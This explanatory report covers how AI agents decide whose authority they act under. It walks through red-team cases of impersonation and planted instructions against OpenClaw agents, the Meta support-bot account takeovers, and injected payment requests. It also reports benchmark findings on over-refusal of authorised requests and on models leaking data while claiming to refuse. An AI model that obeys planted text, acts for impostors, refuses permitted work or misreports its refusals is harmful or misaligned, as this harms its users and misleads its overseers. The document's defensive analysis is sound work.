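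Under agent identity, only the agent's own permission to issue refunds matters, so it pays October's too. The capped arrangement gives the most sensible result, because the agent pays November's refunds for Elif but refuses to pay October's for Ruth. But the harness must trace each refund to one person's instruction, and a batch that Elif started and Marco edited has more than one author.

When a task uses personal connectors, Claude Tag keeps one person in charge of it. Anthropic designed Claude to treat other people's messages in the thread as information, not instructions, and their requests run with the channel's access. The separation of credentials is a firm limit, but the model's judgement determines whether Ruth's remark that October is overdue influences what Claude does for Elif.

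Suppose Dana leaves the company. An agent that logs in with Dana's password stops when the retailer closes the account, unless Dana also created keys that nobody cancelled. Under delegation, how soon the agent stops depends on how long its token lasts. Jones and colleagues note that exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between the two, so cancelling Dana's login may not cancel the token the agent already holds. Their examples include one token that lasts a minute and others that last an hour. If the agent issues five refunds an hour and the payment system doesn't check whether Dana's account still exists, an hour-long token would allow up to five more refunds. A five-minute token would allow fewer than one on average.

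Kasselman and colleagues also propose that systems subscribe to notices such as "user disabled" and stop accepting the affected tokens. Dana's departure doesn't affect an agent with its own identity.

No requester is present when a scheduled job runs, such as when the finance team's agent reconciles payments at 2 a.m. every Friday. Delegation can support this through a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program uses to obtain new access tokens. Jones and colleagues allow one when the user will be absent, but say that servers will not typically issue one in a token exchange. Auth0 doesn't support refresh tokens for on-behalf-of exchange, but it does for an ordinary login, which also leaves the person as the subject. A delegated night job is possible, but it depends on one employee's account and stops, perhaps unexpectedly, when that employee leaves. Running the job under the agent's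 own identity is simpler. Claude Tag does this for routines in a channel, which always use the channel's access and never anyone's personal connectors.

The capped arrangement has a problem here, because without a requester there is no U. The retailer could block the job, treat the person who scheduled it as the requester, or drop the cap at night. The cap prevents Ruth from issuing refunds by day, but if the retailer drops it at night, she could schedule the agent to issue them at two in the morning. The cap works only if a scheduled job keeps the limits of the person who scheduled it.

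The last case doesn't depend on unusual timing. Marco builds a useful agent, connects his own email and finance accounts because that takes two minutes, and shares it with the whole company. Everyone there can now use his access to those accounts through the agent. If Ruth has it issue refunds, other systems will attribute them to Marco, even if he was asleep at the time. None of the formulas gives a safe answer here, because U belongs to someone who didn't make the request.

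OpenAI lets administrators decide who may publish agents with such connections. A builder can also add constraints, such as letting the agent email only addresses at one domain. These constraints limit the agent's actions in an app but do not filter the data it gets back, so Marco could stop the agent from emailing outsiders and still expose his inbox to colleagues. Anthropic likewise tells administrators to connect a dedicated account and never a personal login. Both companies rely on a warning and on the administrator's care, which a builder in a hurry may disregard.

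### The case for giving agents their own rights

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, by Noah Zweben of the Claude Code team, argues that acting as the user no longer works for agents in shared channels.

One premise is that no single person's rights fit a shared task. The example of Elif, Marco and Ruth supports this, since choosing any one of them fails for some part of the work. But the premise doesn't apply to the many requests in a busy channel that come from one person who wants one thing, and Anthropic's own personal connectors now use that person's rights in exactly those cases. The premise also doesn't show that an agent should ignore the requester's rights, only that it needs something besides them, so it is consistent with the capped arrangement.

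Another premise is that work must continue after the user leaves. Zweben writes that the length of task agents can reliably complete has doubled roughly every four months, and that agents now respond to events long after the requester has logged off. But refresh tokens let a delegated agent work overnight, so the user's absence alone doesn't rule out delegation. A stronger argument is that a company's Friday reconciliation shouldn't depend on whether one particular employee still works there. This is a good reason to give scheduled team jobs their own identity, but it doesn't apply to a request that Dana makes at noon and waits for.

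The remaining premise is that logs are clearer when the agent acts under its own name. This is plainly true compared with impersonation, which hides the agent, but doubtful compared with delegation. A service account shows the agent but not the requester, so an investigator has to match its log entries against the agent's own records, whereas a delegated token can show both. *Claude Tag* reports complaints from users on the forum Hacker News that Claude appears in GitHub as a single app for every channel. Claude's pull requests do link back to the Slack thread they came from, which helps in GitHub but not in systems without such links.

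Zweben adds that an administrator can end an agent's access everywhere at once by withdrawing its identity, without searching through dozens of employees' accounts.

The obvious objection is that anyone who can address the agent gains its rights. Zweben concedes that a channel member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's profile allows that. The commentator derivai observes in *Inside Claude Tag for Slack* that a contractor gets the same access as a full-time employee, and a junior analyst the same as the team lead. Pluto Security, a security vendor, notes in its guide *Securing Claude Tag* that by default anyone in a connected workspace can invoke the agent. If four of the retailer's twelve finance employees are allowed to issue refunds and the team's agent is too, the other eight can issue them through the agent without any change to their accounts.

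Anthropic replies that administrators can set Claude's rights for each channel, such as read-only access in a general channel and write access in a private one. They can also limit a channel's profile to what its least-privileged member may see, and on the Enterprise plan they can choose which employees may invoke Claude. The retailer could run one channel where all twelve employees ask questions and another where the four authorised employees request refunds.

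This reply works as long as the agent's rights lie within the rights of every member of the channel. In symbols, A must be contained in U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ U₁₂. When Ruth joins the refund channel, an administrator has to withdraw the agent's refund right, exclude Ruth, or accept that she now has that right. The condition is even harder to meet in public channels, because all of a workspace's public channels share one identity. The agent's rights must then lie within those of the least-privileged person in the workspace, which may leave it of little use to anybody else.

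Zweben recommends starting with a baseline in a few channels and extending access "one deliberate grant at a time", but he also reports that the teams that benefit most grant generous access from the start and cut back later. The objection is strongest during that early period.

A better defence of agent identity is that the company may want people to gain some access through the agent. An employee who isn't allowed into an archive can still ask the archivist a question. Similarly, the retailer might let warehouse staff ask the agent how many refunds were for broken lamps without giving them accounts in the payment system. But an archivist can decide which questions to answer, and the company can hold the archivist accountable for those decisions. A general-purpose agent that can read 50,000 records needs either reliable judgement about who should learn what or, more safely, a tool that returns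 only totals.

Channel profiles leave a further gap even when everybody in the channel has the same rights. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) observes that companies grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, while tasks change by the hour. An agent that coordinates incidents may be able to act on the whole queue even when it is assigned a single incident. The paper also argues that nobody can scope permissions to individual tasks in real systems. That is a fair description of many office applications, whose narrowest permission may cover an entire mailbox, but it is too strong for refunds, because a retailer could issue a token that works for one order and one amount.

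### The case for acting on the user's behalf

The main argument for delegation is that companies have already decided what each employee may do. Those decisions are stored in the file system, the customer database and the payment system, and an agent that works with the requester's rights inherits them. According to Anthropic's help page on connectors, if a person can't open a file in the source system, Claude can't reach it through that person's connector. With agent identity, an administrator has to recreate the same decisions as channel profiles and keep the two consistent. According to *Claude Tag*, most organisations give channels few tools because they want access to depend on who is asking.

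Delegation also addresses the objection to agent identity. Ruth can't get refunds by asking the agent, because it has no permissions of its own. An on-behalf-of token identifies both the person who authorised the action and the program that took it. When that person leaves the company, the agent loses their access once the token and any refresh token expire, at the latest. None of this requires anyone to review channel membership.

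One drawback of using each employee's own access is the number of connections. If each of the twelve finance employees has to log in to four applications, the company depends on 48 connections, while a shared agent needs four. Some of the 48 will expire or lack a permission, and the same request will then succeed for Marco and fail for Elif. Anthropic presents it as an advantage that an agent's abilities don't vary with the requester, and for routine team work this is true.

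A more serious weakness is that an employee's rights are often much too broad for the task. This was tolerable when only people used those rights, because people work slowly and have some sense of what is normal. An administrator who could delete every customer record will probably never do so, but an agent with the same rights might do it by mistake in seconds. Delegation is safer than impersonation only to the extent that G is narrower than U, and a consent screen that asks for access to "your files" hardly narrows G.

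Delegation also brings private material into the task, such as messages in Dana's mailbox that a team agent would have no reason to read. If the agent is working in a shared channel, colleagues may see what it finds there. Zweben argued in June that a channel could never become "a side door into someone's private documents", because Claude used no personal credentials in it. Claude has been able to use those credentials in channels since September. The safeguards are the approval prompt, the option to review every result before it appears, and an automatic check for sensitive content that Anthropic calls "a screen, not a guarantee". The check doesn't consider whether other people in the channel have the same access as the requester.

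### Combining the two

Both vendors already let the choice between delegated authority and a separate agent identity vary by app, channel or request. Much of the dispute comes from treating it as a single choice for the whole company. Delegation suits work that a person asks for, waits for and could have done alone, while a separate identity suits an agent that runs the same job for a team every week. The choice is harder in shared channels, where people with different access rights ask for things that the agent's own accounts can do.

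Anthropic plans to address that with what Zweben calls an identity-aware overlay. Claude would act only when both the channel's profile and the requesting user's permissions allow it (A ∩ U). If it works as described, Ruth could ask the finance agent about orders but could not have it pay refunds. Administrators would also no longer have to choose between keeping a new person out of the channel and reducing the agent's permissions.

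To apply the cap, the harness needs a reliable way to find out what Ruth is allowed to do. The payment system stores her rights there, perhaps under a different username from the one Slack supplies. The harness can request an on-behalf-of token and have the payment system check her rights, which requires Ruth's login, or it can use a central copy of everyone's permissions, which may be out of date. Many companies won't have a central copy that covers every application. They could begin by applying the cap to the few actions where a mistake would do the most harm, such as refunds and deletions, and let the agent answer ordinary questions with its own, deliberately limited rights.

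## Identity errors: acting for the wrong party

A cap based on Ruth's rights gives no protection if the harness identifies Ruth as Elif. That would be an identity error, meaning a mistake about who is asking, whose authority applies, whose data is involved or who is recorded as having acted. An agent can also be wrong about where an instruction came from, because much of the text it reads comes from people other than its user.

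### Five kinds of identity error

| Error | What the agent or its harness gets wrong | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requester | Who is asking | A stranger poses as a customer, and the website agent sends that customer's refund to the stranger |
| Wrong source | Where the instruction came from | A supplier's letter asks for early payment, and the finance agent pays as if Elif had asked |
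| Wrong authority | Whose rights apply | Ruth asks under her own name, and the agent issues a refund that she may not issue |
| Wrong data owner | Whose data it is | A customer asks about "my order" and receives the address of another customer with the same surname |
| Wrong actor on the record | Who acted | Ruth requests a refund, and the payment system records Marco |

Thousands of people lost their Instagram accounts because Meta's AI support assistant acted on requests from the wrong people. Meta had announced the assistant in March 2026, saying it could resolve account problems. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it changed the email address on high-profile accounts for people who did not own them, and that the weakness had apparently existed for months. Meta disclosed the scale a week later, according to *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram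 accounts hacked and stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The assistant was allowed to change an address and an account's owner was allowed to request a change, so the error was in identifying the requester.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes two other kinds of identity error. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents fail. Each agent had an owner, but other people could reach it through email or the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, took instructions from the wrong source. It kept a link to a document of server rules that a non-owner could edit, and it later followed instructions that this person had added, removing members from the Discord server.

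Another agent, Jarvis, managed its owner's mailbox. When a non-owner asked directly for the owner's social security number, Jarvis refused, but it then handed over whole emails containing the number, along with bank and medical details. It withheld the item that looked secret but did not take into account whose mail it was.

When agents pass work to one another, the record can show the wrong actor. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent that gives another agent a summary of the user's request. The receiving agent then calls a system with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The action may be correct, and the error may go unnoticed until somebody has to explain what happened.

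### When the identification is right

An agent can identify everyone correctly and still do damage. When the retailer's agents added 40 euros to every refund, they paid the right customers under the right authority, but the amount was wrong. We can separate such cases from identity errors by asking whether the action would still be wrong if the agent had correct information about everyone involved and nothing else changed. The overpayment would still be wrong, whereas changing the address on an Instagram account would be fine if the owner had asked for it.

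*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts an action as secure only if it has four properties. Two concern the parties and require that the instruction come from an authenticated source and that information flow only where permissions allow. The other two concern judgement and require that the agent pursue the objective its user authorised and that each action serve that objective. Deleting the same file can therefore be routine cleaning or sabotage, depending on who asked and why. An action can have all four properties even if the log records it under a false name, because the properties describe the action, not its record.

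Real incidents often combine poor judgement with a mistake about whose authority counts. The agent Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, complained. Ash knew who Alex was, and the complaint was fair. Removing Alex's name would have been proportionate, but under pressure Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its stored memory and agreed to leave the server. Deleting so much was poor judgement. Agreeing to leave was a mistake about authority, because that decision belonged to Ash's owner, who later overruled the promise.

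The distinction matters when a company chooses a remedy. A better identity check could have protected Instagram's users, but it would not have helped in the case of the 40 euros.

### The confused deputy

Programs acting with the wrong party's authority were a known problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

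Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler could also write debugging notes to a file that the customer named. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write to the directory that held the statistics file. That directory also held the billing file. One customer named the billing file as the file for the debugging notes. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the notes replaced the billing records.

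The code was correct when written but, as Hardy explains, became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Nobody could have discovered this without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Banning the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files, and banning the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. The underlying problem was that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each file.

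The compiler could use any right that either it or the customer held. Restricting it to rights that both held would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, which customers had no right to do. The retailer's finance agent has the same problem if it keeps a log that Ruth may not edit. This limit therefore has to apply to what the agent does at Ruth's request, not to everything it does while serving her.

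Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file. Customers who cannot write to the billing file have no capability for it to give the compiler. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on this principle, so he was also arguing for his company's approach.

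An agent is harder to protect than the compiler because its model may receive its user's request, the company's rules and a stranger's email as one stream of text. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from the name of its statistics file, so a programmer could at least tell them apart.

### From a document to a valid credential

Suppose Elif asks the finance agent to summarise the invoices in a shared inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains a request for a payment, and the model treats it as part of the task. In the path that Surapani and colleagues describe, the finance agent hands this request to a payments agent without the read-only restriction. The payments agent attaches a valid credential and sends the payment order.

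The payment system receives a valid token for payments but not the conversation, so it cannot detect that Elif never decided to pay. Even the capped arrangement fails if Elif has the right to make payments, because the cap checks the order against her rights, not against what she asked for.

Software between the model and the payment system could make that comparison, but common toolkits leave it to the developer to add. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined public code for three toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a company choose which tools its agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. A refund tool could therefore reject an incorrectly formatted account number but accept a thief's correctly formatted one.

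The defaults matter because many models attempt such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%, although both groups included models with high rates. The tests ran in a sandbox, so nothing was stolen. The higher average rate among cheaper models is a concern because they are a natural choice for agents that answer thousands of customers.

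### SudoBench: telling the model who may do what

Models might do better if the harness gave them the requester's identity and permissions. Siu and colleagues tested this with SudoBench, published in November 2026. They audited the four programs in the OpenClaw family by tracing the code that builds the model's prompt in each.

| Program | Keeps a stable user identifier | What the model receives about the sender | Check on the sender |
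|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No | Message text only | Some tools for the owner only |
| NemoClaw | No | Message text only | List of chats that may reach the agent |
| SecLawAI | No | Chat number and first name | None found |
| IronClaw | Yes | Message text only | Tenant and ownership checks |

SecLawAI takes the user's first name from the messaging service Telegram, where people can change their first names and many have the same one. IronClaw stores a proper identifier and uses it to keep tenants separate, but leaves it out of the prompt. The audit found no program that compares a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the text that led to it. Once a message gets through, the model makes almost every decision about authority. The audit covers versions from late April 2026, so later releases may differ.

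The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm with six staff and two clients. Both scenarios in a pair have the same request, tool, target and any document text. They differ only in one fact from the harness, which determines whether the model should act or refuse.

Each of the three families has 45 pairs. In the confused-deputy family, the same request comes from a user who has the necessary permission and from one who does not. In the source-label family, a memo might ask the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague, and the memo comes from either a verified employee or an unverified outsider. In the scope-check family, the memo always comes from a verified employee, but the session's permissions cover the requested action in only one half of each pair.

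Joint pass is the share of pairs in which a model acts in the authorised half and refuses in the unauthorised half. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, although the first would get a perfect score on a test with only legitimate requests, and the second on a test with only attacks.

The test covered ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. The harness gave them either no context, as in the audited programs, or one or both of two aids. A source label shows who wrote a document and whether the harness verified the author. A capability list, in this benchmark, shows the actions that the session permits. The researchers calculated the last row of the table by assuming that an ideal blocker stopped every unauthorised call.

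| What the harness adds | Joint pass | Authorised requests completed | Unauthorised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8% | 61.0% | 40.1% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 63.2% | 54.4% |
| Capability lists | 45.9% | 61.0% | 83.3% |
| Both | 49.3% | 62.9% | 85.6% |
| Both, with an ideal blocker | 62.9% | 62.9% | 100% |

Without context, the two halves of a pair look the same to the model, so it can pass both only by luck. A model that tossed a coin for each half would pass both in 25% of pairs. The models scored lower because they usually responded the same way to both halves, and in 55% of pairs they carried out both requests.

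With both aids, the models refused unauthorised requests much more reliably, but they completed authorised ones at nearly the same rate as before and still failed 37% of them. In the source-label family, six of the ten models scored lower with both aids than with source labels alone, so more context did not always help.

### Why blocking cannot repair the failures

A blocker can act only on calls that the model makes. Suppose Elif asks for a refund that she is allowed to issue, and the model refuses, saying that financial data is sensitive. The model makes no call, so the blocker can't correct the refusal. A program that issued the refund anyway would have to work out what Elif wanted, which is the job the retailer gave the model. With an ideal blocker, joint pass therefore equals the share of authorised requests that the model completes, 62.9%.

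An ideal blocker would change which model scores best. Grok 4.20 scored only 17.0% with both aids because it refused just 32% of unauthorised requests. With the blocker it would reach 78.5%, the highest of the ten models. GPT-5.4 would stay at 33.3% because it already refused nearly every unauthorised request but completed only a third of authorised ones.

A company should be careful about choosing a more willing model on this basis. A program can check a user's permissions by looking them up, but it can block a request that came from a stranger's document only if it knows which text caused the call. Siu and colleagues treat their blocker as an upper bound in such cases.

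To find out why models failed authorised requests, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 500 of the failures. In 22%, the tested model objected that the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning anyone's permissions. In 12%, it claimed that an authorisation was missing, although the harness had not reported one missing. Another third had other causes, such as confusion about the task, and the remaining third were unclear, partly because the records kept only the beginning of each response.

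Oddly, the models also seemed more cautious about sensitive subjects than about the risk of a leak. With both aids, they carried out neither half of 45.5% of scope-check pairs involving restricted personnel files, compared with 12.7% of pairs that involved sending data outside the firm.

The test harness caused some failures by stopping a model after five turns. This limit accounted for 15% of the failures on authorised requests with both aids, and excluding those failures raises the completion rate to 66.7%. The source-label family also assumes that a verified colleague may assign work to the agent, which a stricter company might not allow.

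The main pattern still held in a fictional hospital, where the relevant aid again raised joint pass in all three families. Repeating the benchmark five times on five models changed a score by only three points on average.

The main runs took place on 24 April and 3 May 2026. Several of the developers have since released newer models, so the percentages may be out of date, but a better model would not change why a blocker cannot complete a request.

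### A familiar name in a new channel

SudoBench assumes that the harness has identified the sender correctly. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which the agent, Ash, had to do this itself. A researcher who did not own Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred these requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID, which does not change with the display name, did not match Chris's, and refused again.

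The researcher next contacted Ash in a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its recorded suspicions from there, and it accepted the name. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the researcher rename it and reassign administrative access.

The user ID was the same in both channels, but in the new one Ash had nothing to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord, but is harder for an agent that people also reach through other services. It would also leave the comparison to the model, even though the harness could do it more reliably.

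Ash could check the ID, which seems to conflict with the SudoBench audit's finding that OpenClaw gives the model only the message text. Ash ran an earlier version and had wide access to its own machine, and either might explain the difference.

An agent can also reject the right person. Two other agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, which was false, but they relied on confirmation from the Discord account that was supposedly compromised. If the claim had been true, the impostor could have given the same confirmation, and the agents would have ignored their real owner.

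A case study can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't show how often the failure occurs. Several researchers had tried and failed to pose as Ash's owner before one succeeded, and the team did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate how often such attempts succeed.

The conditions were also unusual. The participants were trying to cause failures, the agents had unrestricted access to their machines' command line, and Ash ran on a single model, Kimi K2.5. A company with a different setup can't assume its agents would accept the false name, but it can easily test whether they treat a known sender differently in a new channel.

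### How errors grow with volume

Suppose an agent makes an identity error in 0.1% of requests. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate. The table applies this formula to the refund rates given earlier, assuming Dana's agent works four hours a day.

| | Requests a day | Average errors a day | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
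| Dana's agent | 20 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Finance team's agent | 480 | 0.48 | 38% |
| Customer-facing agent | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |

An error rate that Dana would hardly notice causes about three errors a day on the website. To bring the daily chance of an error down to Dana's 2%, the customer-facing agent would need an error rate of about one in 150,000.

The retailer could easily miss the problem in a small trial. If it tried the agent on 20 requests a day for 20 working days, it would have a 67% chance of seeing no errors.

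The formula treats requests as independent, but a company's agents often share a model, instructions and settings, and a mistake in any of these tends to recur whenever the same circumstances do. Siu and colleagues ran 15 of their pairs five times on two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same joint outcome in all five runs for 80% of the pairs, and Qwen 3.6 Plus for 93%. If the runs had been independent, each with a 60% chance of passing, only about 9% of pairs would have had the same outcome every time. A request that a model handles wrongly once is therefore likely to go wrong again.

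*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in rough numerical estimates. On one data set, the errors of two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. The random variation around a model's usual answer was close to independent, so most of the correlation came from the questions. These were small models doing a different task, so the figures can't be applied directly to identity errors.

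Correlated errors may leave the average unchanged but concentrate the harm. Suppose a faulty setting affects the customer-facing agent on one day in a hundred and causes an identity error in 10% of that day's requests. The average is still three errors a day, but the chance of any error on a given day falls from 95% to 1%, and a bad day has 300 errors. The retailer could go three months without an error and conclude that the agent was safe.

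Correlated errors also make it less effective to have a second model check every request. If each model independently got one request in a thousand wrong, both would be wrong on one request in a million, or roughly once every 11 months on the retailer's website. If the second model repeated half of the first model's errors, 1.5 errors would get through every day.

A checker from another developer may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often on wrong answers when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. On one of its data sets, combining 15 models did not reduce their shared bias, whereas independent errors would have reduced it by a factor of nearly four. A check that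 doesn't use a model, such as comparing a refund's destination with the account that paid for the order, is less likely to repeat the model's mistake.

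## One agent serving a team with different rights

An agent that identifies Elif, Marco and Ruth correctly still has to decide what to do when they want different things. They have different permissions, each may know things the others should not learn, and any of them can tell the agent to undo what a colleague just requested. An agent with a single user has to satisfy only one person and has no one else in the conversation to keep secrets from.

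### Several people in one role

Chat models receive their input as messages labelled by role, typically "system" for the operator's rules, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model's replies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that this format has no separate role for a second user. A harness that serves a team therefore usually puts everyone's messages in the one user role, with the sender's name in front of each.

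Training builds in the same assumption. Developers usually train a model on examples with one user and one best reply, then refine it using a single quality score for each reply, which can't record that the reply is right for Elif and wrong for Ruth.

### The decision problem

Yang and colleagues describe the task of a shared agent as a constrained optimisation problem:

Choose the action a that maximises Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C_shared, Π).

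An action can be a reply, a tool call or a decision to disclose something. For each user i, uᵢ measures how well the action serves that user, given the user's private information Cᵢ and authority level pᵢ. The weight wᵢ sets how much that user's interests count. Π is the company's policy, C_shared is the information the policy lets the agent share, and F is the set of actions the policy permits. In words, the agent should find the permitted action that serves the team best overall.

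The constraint takes priority over the weights. If Ruth isn't allowed to issue refunds, paying October's refunds at her request is outside F, however much weight her wishes carry. The agent uses the weights only to choose among permitted actions, such as when it decides whose report to finish first.

The formula doesn't specify where the weights come from. In their tests of conflicting instructions, the researchers rank users by a fixed authority level, but they warn companies against relying on seniority alone and recommend explicit rules based on ownership, delegation and consent. For example, if Marco is responsible for one batch of refunds, he may deserve the final say on it even if Elif is his manager.

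### Muses-Bench

Muses-Bench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built around this problem, tests 26 models on three tasks.

In the first task, users give conflicting instructions. A chief executive might halt a project while an engineer asks the agent to continue it. The selection score measures whether the agent accepts the right instructions. It equals twice the number of valid instructions accepted, divided by the total number accepted plus the total number valid. An agent that accepts three of four valid instructions and one invalid one scores 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 4), or 75%. The execution score measures how many checkable requirements, such as a word limit, the agent's output meets.

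In the access-control task, the agent guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Another model plays the employees, some of whom falsely claim permission or apply pressure. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users to whom the agent discloses nothing and grants no access. The utility score is the share of authorised users who receive what they asked for.

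The third task is to schedule a meeting. In half the scenarios, participants state their availability at the start, and in the other half the agent has to ask. The agent succeeds if the chosen time suits everyone who must attend.

| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0% | 92.2% | 98.1% | 92.9% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 84.1% | 69.4% |
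| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 73.9% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9% | 89.3% | 99.9% | 60.4% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9% | 79.9% | 77.3% | 97.5% | 62.5% |

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never disclosed anything to the wrong person, but it failed about 40% of the people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them but leaked far more. A company that compared only privacy scores would choose GPT-5.6-Sol, and its employees might soon look for ways around the agent. GLM-5.3 did well on both privacy and service, so a model doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other.

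Privacy scores also fell as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7% in the first round and 91.1% by the tenth. A single-exchange test would therefore have found a violation for about one unauthorised user in 300, compared with one in 11 by the tenth round. Across the models, most of the decline came in the first six rounds. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request but later revealed a sensitive session identifier, while still saying that direct access was prohibited.

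Scheduling was the hardest task, and even the best model, GLM-5.3, failed in about one case in five. It succeeded in 85.2% of cases when participants gave their availability at the start and in 75.0% when it had to ask for it. Llama 3 70B announced Wednesday at 10:30 as the agreed time just after a participant had ruled it out.

The researchers had three people rate each of 60 access-control and scheduling cases from 1 to 5. The average was 4.18 for plausibility and 4.67 for whether a response labelled as a failure really was one. These ratings support the design of the cases but do not validate every score. The scheduling results also depend on the model that plays the employees. Success rates fell by 3 to 28 points when the researchers used a weaker one.

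### The same tasks with one speaker

Yang and colleagues tested whether some of these failures might have nothing to do with teams by repeating the tasks on four models with only one person speaking. For scheduling, a single organiser answered from all the participants' calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 points, and GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it had everyone's availability from the start. The participants' constraints were the same, so most of the difficulty came from keeping track of separate people.

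The results for access control were more mixed. All four models served authorised users better when nobody else was speaking, and GPT-5.2's usefulness rose from 60.3% to 99.5%. In that setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also protected information better, but the other three models did worse, with GPT-5.2 falling from 100% to 68.1%. The researchers suggest that the presence of legitimate users had kept those three models following the policy. Moving sensitive requests from a channel into private chats may therefore make leaks more likely if the company relies on the model to refuse.

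### Written policies and outside checks

Giving the model clearer rules may not fix such problems. For the task with conflicting instructions, Yang and colleagues added a verified list of each user's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Execution improved by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B, fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not clearly change for GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o mini.

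Prior assumptions about rank can also affect a model's performance. When the prompt gave the most authority to someone with a junior title, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, despite instructions that authority depended on who owned the task. Three other models showed no clear effect.

The researchers also tried a gate that passed only the highest-ranking users' requests to the model. GPT-4o mini gained 15.3 points, while Qwen3-30B scored 5.2 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Such a gate can discard information that the model needs. If Marco writes that one batch has already been paid, a gate that passes only Elif's messages could cause the agent to pay it again.

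Checks outside the model look more promising for protecting confidential information. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) moves permission decisions into code around the model. The code looks up each user's rights, has the model write each person's reply from a separate prompt, and blocks any reply containing a protected string that its recipient may not see. On the access-control task from Muses-Bench, all four models tested scored 100% on privacy. DeepSeek V4 Pro's usefulness rose from 59.7% to 98.9%, and GPT-4.1 nano's from 25.7% to 58.9%.

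The perfect privacy score largely follows from the design, because the final check searches for the same strings that the test counts as leaks. If Marco earned 4,180 euros a month, a reply telling Ruth that he earned "a little over four thousand" could pass both the check and the test. The improvement in usefulness is more informative, though it required processing more text because the model writes a separate reply for each person.

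### Memory that several agents share

Checks on replies don't control what agents can read. Agents on long projects keep notes, and a company may let several agents share one store. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested whether MemClaw, a shared memory service, stopped agents from reading notes they weren't allowed to see, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

The experiment used four groups of six agents, called fleets, within one tenant (a single customer organisation). One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself. Each of the 24 agents then tried to find all eight secrets, making 192 attempts in total. Only 28 should have succeeded, 24 for the fleet secrets and four for the private ones.

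Semantic search, which finds records by similarity of meaning, returned the secret in 72 of the 164 attempts (43.9%) in which the agent had no right to see it. It also missed the secret in four of the 28 attempts in which the agent was entitled to find it. The service applied a fleet filter to its searches, but the filter did not reliably exclude unauthorized records.

When the researchers fetched records directly by identifier, they obtained the secret in all 164 forbidden cases. This result alone doesn't prove a fault, because they used a key that is supposed to give access to the whole tenant. A smaller follow-up did prove one, because an agent with its own key and no right to read other fleets' records could still fetch one. The service had correctly identified the agent but then checked only whether the record belonged to the same tenant. MemClaw fixed this the next day, and all 36 forbidden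 attempts in a repeat test failed.

In a separate test of how information spreads, agents made 80 searches for facts belonging to another fleet and found none. That result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 4.6%. The earlier test on the same service produced 72 leaks, so this result doesn't show that search kept fleets apart in general.

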